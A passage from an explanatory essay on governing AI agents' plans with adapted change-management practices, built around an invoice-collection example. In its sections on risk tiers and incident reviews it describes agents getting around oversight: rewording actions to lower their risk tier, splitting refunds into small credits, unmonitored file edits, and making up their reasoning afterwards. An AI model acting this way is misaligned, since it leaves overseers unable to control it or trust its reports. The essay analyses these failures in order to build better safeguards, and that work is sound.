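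A standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the sender repeats a request, so the receiving system can recognise the repeat and ignore it. In the main experiment, attaching keys reduced the share of runs with duplicates only from 53% to 45%, because only three of the 12 tasks used a system that checked them. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 systems check keys, the two commercial models recovered in 97% of the cases they could otherwise complete, up from 33%, and produced no duplicates. This change to the receiving systems produced the largest improvement, with no change to the models.

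The timing of the fault also mattered. On four tasks with several parts, the commercial models had the following recovery rates:

| When the fault occurred | Simple retry | Check what happened, then retry if needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before anything changed | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Checking first helped a great deal when the action had already succeeded, because the agent only had to find this out. It helped much less when the action had stopped halfway, and all the successes there came from one of the four tasks. On another task, the agent failed because the interrupted operation had left a lock on the files. An agent may see that half the work is missing and still have no permitted way to repair it.

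With only 12 tasks, each repeated many times, the averages depend heavily on which tasks were chosen. In the main experiment, for example, the results were compatible with keys having anything from no benefit over simple retrying to a benefit of 24 percentage points. Despite its name, *UndoBench* mainly tests whether agents can avoid doing something twice. Sah and colleagues left out sagas because the agents had no ready-made reverse actions, and restoring saved states partly because nobody can take a snapshot of another company's payment system. Agents that work with outside companies face the same obstacles.

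The invoice firm could give each action a key made from the plan's version, the step and the customer's number. Its email system could reject a second reminder with the same key, but the collector would have to agree to check keys too in order to prevent duplicate referrals. The key would not help with a referral that was wrong the first time.

### How many plans contain an irreversible step

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who connect their own software to its models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's Claude model classified the calls, and the company often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

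This is much lower than the 21% of all tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled R4, but the two figures are compatible. An agent may read dozens of files or records for every message it sends, and the two studies used different tools and definitions.

A small rate per call can still add up over a long plan. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the probability that a plan with 200 calls contained at least one would be

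1 − (1 − 0.008)^200 ≈ 0.80

or about 80%. The figure would be 8% for 10 calls and 98% for 500.

But the calls aren't independent, because what an agent does next depends on its task. An agent that edits code may make 200 calls without contacting anyone, while an agent that has just emailed one customer will probably email another. The same average is consistent with very different results. Suppose 1,000 plans have 200 calls each and 0.8% of all the calls are irreversible, which makes 1,600:

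| How the 1,600 irreversible calls are spread | Plans with at least one |
|---|---:|
| At random | about 800 |
| At least one in every plan | 1,000 |
| 40 each in a few mailing campaigns | 40 |
| 200 each in plans that do nothing else | 8 |

The true share could therefore be anywhere between 0.8% and 100%. Anthropic can't narrow this range from the data because it can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same session. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and jobs with many calls have more weight in the sample, so the average is probably a poor guide to plans that deal with customers.

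The invoice plan shows how far a single plan can be from Anthropic's average. If it used one call for each of 400 merges, 1,200 emails, 4,000 changes of terms and 150 referrals to the collector, it would make 5,750 calls. The emails and referrals alone would be 23% of these, almost 30 times the average. Errors in these calls can also share a cause. If the planner has misunderstood which invoices are overdue, it can make the same mistake in hundreds of emails, whereas independent errors would affect only a few.

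### The four steps of the invoice plan

A reviewer could classify the steps of the plan as follows, on the assumption that the firm backs up its database before it starts:

| Step | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicate records | R1 at first, later R2 or R3 | The firm has a copy, but payments and letters soon depend on the merged records |
| Email late payers | R4 | Nobody can make a customer forget a message |
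| Cut payment terms | R2 at best | The firm can restore the old terms and offer a credit, but some customers may leave |
| Use a debt collector | R4 | The collector has the customer's details and may already have called |

The third step's class is the most debatable. Changing 4,000 database entries from 60 to 30 is easy to reverse, and a reviewer who looked only at the database would call it R1. But the new terms have no effect until customers hear about them. Waghmare and Sufi classify a message as R4 if sending it is the purpose of the action, but they classify a change that merely triggers a notification by whether the agent can reverse the change. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. Under either classification, the step is irreversible for a customer who has signed with a competitor.

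The second and fourth steps have the same class but deserve very different levels of concern. If a reminder offends someone, an apology and a credit will usually satisfy them, even though the email remains in their inbox. A visit from a debt collector over a debt the customer never owed may end the relationship and lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. The firm can ask the collector to return the account, if the contract allows it, but this only prevents further contact. A reviewer therefore has to judge the possible harm separately from the class.

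Classifying each step on its own also hides how a later step can make an earlier one impossible to undo fully. The firm can undo the merge on Monday, but on Thursday the executor emails demands based on the merged records. After that, restoring the database will correct a wrongly merged account, but it won't withdraw a demand the account's owner has already read. If the credit controller checks the merges on Tuesday or Wednesday, the firm can still correct a mistake before any customer knows about it.

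## Which practices carry over, and in what form

Most software practices still apply in an altered form. For example, holding the emails until somebody has checked the merges is still change management, but with the gate moved to the last moment when a mistake is easy to correct. The table separates plans that act inside a software system, such as reorganising a database, from plans that act on people and organisations outside it.

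| Practice | What it assumes | Inside software | Outside software | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A reader can see the fault | Partly | Partly | One close review of the whole plan by people who know those affected |
| Approving the exact change | What runs is what the reviewer read | Yes, once the plan is code | Only where software can check | Typed limits, and approvals that lapse |
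| Independent reviewers | Reviewers don't share the author's mistakes | Partly | Partly | Reviewers with different information, plus database checks |
| Canary | A small part resembles the whole | Usually | Only for many similar actions | A pilot with a control group, without the largest customers |
| Health metrics | Harm soon shows in something the team measures | Usually | Seldom | Named observers and a long follow-up |
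| Error budget | Failures are small, numerous and alike | Usually | Not if one loss can outweigh the rest | A limit on the largest single loss |
| Rollback | The team can restore the earlier state | Often | Seldom | Prepared compensation, and approval before irreversible steps |
| Risk tiers | Somebody can tell risky from safe without the author's help | Mostly | Partly | Tiers based on effects and recipients |
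| Small batches | Reviewers can judge each piece alone | Usually | Often not | Small stages within a plan reviewed as a whole |
| Stop conditions | Somebody can stop the work and leave it in a safe state | Yes | Yes, with preparation | Agreed limits and a fallback for each step |
| Change freeze | Waiting is safer than acting | Usually | Usually | A calendar that includes the people affected |
| Incident review | Records and witnesses show what happened | Yes | Yes, with outside records | A review that doesn't rely on the agent's explanation |

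### Risk tiers

Putting every change through the same process leaves teams too little attention for the dangerous ones, and DORA lists it among the common mistakes in change approval. The usual remedy is to sort changes into risk tiers and check the riskier tiers more thoroughly.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version for agents. One set of rules blocks some actions outright, another lets harmless actions through, and a person decides on the rest. The rules reflect how easily somebody could undo an action and how much damage it could do. Categories that are too coarse hold up safe actions, and ones that are too fine become a burden to keep up to date.

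A planner can influence its own tier by how it describes an action, since "update account status" sounds safer than "refer to debt collector". Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier to prevent this. The classifier reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When the company tried including that text, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users wanted. But without that text, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

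An agent can also get the same result through an action in a lower tier. Claude Code lets agents edit files inside a project without a classifier check, because people can review those edits later. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because of unmonitored file edits.

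*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a company that requires approval for large refunds, where the support agent issues several small credits instead. Tallam would require approval for the effect, giving a customer something of value, whatever tool the agent uses. Similarly, a rule about the firm's "refer to collector" function would miss an executor that emailed the collector a spreadsheet. A rule about sending customers' details outside the firm would cover both the function and the email.

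Sorting should be stricter when a miss would do more harm. Anthropic's classifier begins with a quick filter, which wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter blocked, which cuts wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. A programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day would probably want both stages. For 150 referrals to a debt collector, the filter alone might be better, because it would cause only about 13 unnecessary reviews if its error rates carried over, which nobody has shown.

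### Small batches and harm that adds up

Small changes are easier to review, and when something breaks there are fewer possible causes. Keeping changes small works as long as reviewers can judge each one alone.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) defines the exception formally. An agent takes a series of actions, and a monitor finds each one safe in its immediate context:

safe(*a*ₜ | context*ₜ*) = true for every step *t*

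A series of actions may break a safety rule even if each action is allowed. For example, an agent may have permission to read an internal document and to send an email, but if the document contains passwords, doing both can leak them. A monitor that checks each action separately can't detect this, however accurate it is.

The invoice plan has a similar fault, though 30-day terms and debt collectors are both common. A customer with a 45-day-old invoice gets no reminder in the second step, because the payment isn't late on 60-day terms. If the executor applies the new 30-day terms to existing invoices, the third step makes the payment 15 days overdue, and the fourth can pass it to a debt collector before the customer has heard of any problem.

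A reviewer can find this fault by following one customer through the whole plan. Tallam proposes a similar automatic check. An agent told to clean up a calendar may have the authority to cancel any one meeting, so the system looks at all the planned cancellations together and asks for approval if there are too many. The firm could likewise count the customers the plan would send to the collector without a reminder, and require that number to be zero.

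Separate plans can also add up. If a planner submits one plan for overdue invoices, another for prices and a third for credit limits, all three may affect the same customer while each reviewer sees only a moderate change. To prevent this, the firm needs a record of what it has done to each customer, and perhaps a limit of one unwelcome change per quarter. But reviewing everything that happens to a customer is a large job, which small batches were meant to avoid. A workable compromise is to review the totals and combinations once, then carry out the plan in small stages.

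### Stop conditions, freezes and incident reviews

Claude Code stops the agent and hands over to a person if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, it ends the session. The rule doesn't require measuring harm, because repeated refusals are already a sign that something is wrong. The invoice firm could likewise stop its executor after the email system rejects three messages.

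Stopping a plan partway can also do harm. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes an agent that is shut down after sending two of the invitations to a five-person meeting. The paper suggests that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a message telling those two people that the meeting may not happen. Stopping the invoice plan after 600 emails would do little damage, but stopping in the middle of a merge could leave a customer's invoices under one account number and their payments under another. The executor should therefore finish or reverse the current record before it stops. The stop also has to reach any other agents the executor has started and any emails it has scheduled for the next morning.

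In a change freeze, a team temporarily releases nothing except urgent repairs, because a failure would do more harm than usual or few engineers are at work. Online shops often have one before Christmas. Freezes carry over easily if their dates take into account the people a plan affects. The firm might stop referring customers to the collector over a public holiday, when a wrongly accused customer couldn't reach the credit controller. But waiting can also do harm, for example if the legal deadline for recovering a debt passes. And if the planner keeps producing plans during the freeze, reviewers will return to a backlog and be tempted to hurry.

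A blameless incident review tries to establish what went wrong without punishing people for their mistakes, so that they have less reason to hide them. The firm needs the manager to be honest in the review, and a manager who feared punishment might be reluctant to admit skimming the plan. The planner's account is unreliable for a different reason. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to make up its reasoning.

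The review should therefore start with the approved plan, the information the planner had, and the logs of the systems it affected. The firm can also give the planner the same information 20 times and count how often it repeats the mistake, a test that is impossible with a human witness. If the review leads to a new prompt, the firm can test it like any other software change.

### The case that most of the model carries over

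Software change management works when an agent plans to rewrite a program, because the resulting code change can go through the usual tests, canary and rollback. The plan itself hardly needs a gate, except for steps that delete something permanently or send data elsewhere. Much of what agents do is software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Anthropic also reports that the proportion of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025.

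Approving each action also slows work down. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. It reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier than under the previous default.

Cloud companies have adapted the release process to agents. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* describes three tiers of approval. A minor change to a prompt's wording needs only automated checks, and a connection to a new tool also needs peer review. A new model or greater autonomy needs approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. The automated checks run first so that reviewers don't spend time on changes that fail them. Teams also test their rollback procedures every quarter. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment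 change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* adds a separate rating for business impact and a periodic check that each agent still fits the firm's processes.

This is sensible advice about changes to agents, but it does not cover their plans. If an approver doesn't respond, AWS allows automatic approval of low-risk changes and sends riskier ones to a backup approver. Copying that automatic approval would be dangerous. If a step can't be undone, a lack of response should always count as a rejection, even if somebody has classed the step as low-risk.

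Tallam's architecture comes closer to governing plans. One "plane" decides whether an action is acceptable, given the agent's authority and what it has already done. The other four are the firm's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data, which put the decision into effect. Instead of only allowing or blocking an action, the system can choose among six interventions:

| Intervention | Effect | Example in the invoice plan |
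|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the work during a check | Hold an email while software looks for a recent payment |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to someone with more authority | Ask the sales director about a large account |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with less authority | Let the executor read accounts but not edit them |
| Modify | Rewrites the action before it happens | Replace a legal threat with the approved reminder |
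| Defer | Waits for a condition, up to a deadline | Send nothing until the merge check is complete |
| Rollback | Returns to a saved point and compensates for later actions | Separate wrongly merged records |

The system can judge a whole plan before its first action, and it requires explicit authorisation for any action that nobody can compensate for. These are the right additions to the software model. However, few of today's agent systems let an outside program intervene while the agent is forming its plan, which Tallam considers the most valuable time to intervene. The architecture also controls an agent's authority but not its judgement. Tallam acknowledges that it does nothing to improve an agent whose actions are authorised but poor, and cutting payment terms to 30 days may be such an action.

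The evidence for these proposals is uneven. The AWS guidance gives no test results. Tallam tested only the decision-making software, with simulated agents and controls. Across 5,000 random delegation chains, no agent gained authority that the one before it lacked, and decisions took microseconds. The software therefore applies its rules correctly and quickly, but the tests can't show whether the rules would prevent harm in a real firm.

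Much more evidence supports Anthropic's classifier, mostly from coding. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples. Anthropic then strengthened it, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers, because people who chose different modes may have been doing different work.

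*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Approval requirements can loosen as an agent proves reliable. Loosening them is reasonable for frequent, similar tasks, but a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. By the rule of three, 300 plans without serious harm are still compatible with a serious-harm rate of one in 100.

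### Where to put the checkpoints

*StepSafe* (2026) identifies two moments that existing monitors don't learn to recognise: when a risk first becomes visible, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. A useful checkpoint falls between them. For the merges, that means after the executor combines the records on Monday and before Thursday's emails.

Customers hear about the new payment terms long before the first clear sign of harm, which is a lost renewal. A checkpoint therefore can't use that sign to stop the change before the same customer hears about it. But waiting for the pilot customers' renewals before announcing the terms more widely can protect everyone else.

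*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: approval before an action, review after it, and human input only when a warning sign appears. Review afterwards suits the merge, as long as it happens before the emails are sent, but it is a poor choice for the emails. Judging only the final result is worse, because an agent can do irreversible damage and still get a passing score, as *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) points out.

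Programmers can often rely on watching the agent and stepping in. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically than new users, but also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A late interruption may waste only some work when the agent is writing code, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

A checkpoint also needs specific conditions to check. In an example from *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a user tells an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus. Two employees match the name and the user has given no reason for the bonus, so a program outside the agent blocks the payment and lists what is missing. Once the agent has identified the right Sarah, a second check looks for explicit approval in the conversation, finds none, and blocks the payment again. The collector step could use similar checks, but the firm should look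 for approval in a separate record rather than in the conversation, where a passing remark can look like consent.

### A rebuilt gate for the invoice plan

Before anyone approves the rebuilt plan, the executor does a dry run and the planner turns each step into typed limits. The new terms apply only to future invoices. The sales director removes the five largest late payers from the plan and phones them instead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends giving approvers a packet that shows an action's effects and the evidence for it. The manager's packet would include the merges, the drafted emails, the collector's list and the results that would stop the plan.

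The manager then makes seven decisions:

| Day | Decision | Evidence required first | What can still go wrong |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve the plan and start the merge | Dry run and list of possible harms | A harm that nobody listed |
| 3 | Email 60 customers | Credit controller's check of the merges | A wrong merge that looks right |
| 10 | Email the rest | Mail server's log, and replies from the pilot and control groups | Harm to fewer than about one customer in 20 |
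| 24 | Move 1,000 random customers to 30-day terms | Payments and complaints since the emails | Some of the 1,000 leave |
| 38 | Send 10 accounts to the collector | Check of all 150 accounts for disputes and recent payments | The collector mistreats a debtor |
| 66 | Send the other 140 | Collector's records, call recordings and interviews | Harm that 10 accounts were too few to reveal |
| 389 | Move the other 3,000 customers to 30-day terms | Twelve months of renewals in both groups | A loss of customers too small to detect |

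If the manager also reviews the 15 largest accounts on the collector's list individually, the total is 22 approvals over a year, which is few enough to make each one carefully. The original plan needed one, and approving every email and referral separately would take 1,350. The credit controller's checks might take another four working days.

The waits are a bigger burden than the approvals. The executor could have finished the original plan in a day or two, but the rebuilt version takes 66 days to reach the last referral and 389 to reach the last change of terms. These figures cover only the planned waits. Time spent waiting for an approver, which DORA recommends measuring, would add to them.

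If the firm invoices £1 million a month, spread evenly over its customers, the pilot brings forward £250,000 and leaves the other £750,000 until the following year. Borrowing £750,000 for a year at 8% to cover the delay would cost £60,000.

In return, if the shorter terms drive away 2% of customers, the firm loses about 20 in the pilot and has a chance to avoid losing 60 more. At average sales of £3,000 each, those 60 are worth £180,000 a year. But the firm can avoid that loss only if it notices the problem, and if 90% of customers normally renew, a drop of two percentage points in the pilot would be clearly distinguishable from chance less than half the time. A drop of five points almost certainly would be, and catching it would save about 150 customers. The pilot is therefore more useful for preventing a large loss than for detecting a small one.

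*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of debt collection calls to consumers behind on their loans, supports the long follow-up. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones, though replacing them with people six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those whom only people had called, and were more likely to miss later payments. Business customers may behave differently, but a firm that stopped measuring after a month could easily miss an effect like this.

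Even after all seven decisions, the gate would miss some harm. If ten accounts show no problem, the harm rate at the collector could still be 26%. The evidence wouldn't show whether customers paid the firm by delaying payment to their own suppliers. If the firm retrains the planner on approved plans, the planner may also learn what makes a packet look convincing. And the gate is far too much work for small plans, since nobody would spend four days on checking and a year on follow-up to collect £5,000.

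### Plans for which no such gate is enough

Some plans allow few of the safeguards used for software changes. If an AI system proposes that the firm publicly accuse a competitor of fraud, the firm can't try this on 5% of the public or take it back, and if the accusation is false, the damage may emerge only through years of litigation. Signing a ten-year exclusive contract poses much the same problems. Adding reviewers would help somewhat, but less so if they tend to miss the same things.

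Other plans are unsuitable because nobody can judge them in time, or at all. A plan to buy shares during a sudden fall in prices may be worthless by the time a manager has read it. A firm without a chemist can't meaningfully approve a new industrial process, however clearly the planner explains it. And if a plan mainly affects people the firm never hears from, reviewers at a checkpoint may see no complaints even if the plan is harming them.

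The firm could narrow the agent's authority, for example by setting a daily trading limit small enough that the firm could afford a run of bad decisions. Narrower authority makes agents less useful, but the loss can be modest. Tallam cites CaMeL, a system that restricts where an agent's data can flow. An agent completed 77% of the tasks in a security benchmark with CaMeL and 84% without it. But a spending limit wouldn't stop an agent from making a public accusation, which costs almost nothing.

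Another option is to have people carry out the AI system's advice. The credit controller could phone all 150 debtors instead of sending them to a collector. At 20 minutes a call, this would take 50 hours, but the controller would find out about a disputed invoice in the first minute and could stop there. If the results of Choi and colleagues carry over to business customers, a human caller might also collect more than an AI one. But using people adds little protection if they simply work through the list, and it doesn't correct bad advice. A sales director who follows a recommendation to cut payment terms will lose the same customers as an agent that cuts them automatically.

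The firm can also refuse the plan or drop its most dangerous step. It could keep the 60-day terms and offer a discount for early payment, accepting that some cash will arrive later. Refusing the plan makes people safer only if what the firm does instead is safer. The 150 debtors gain nothing if the manager rejects the AI system's plan and then sends the same list to the collector unchecked.
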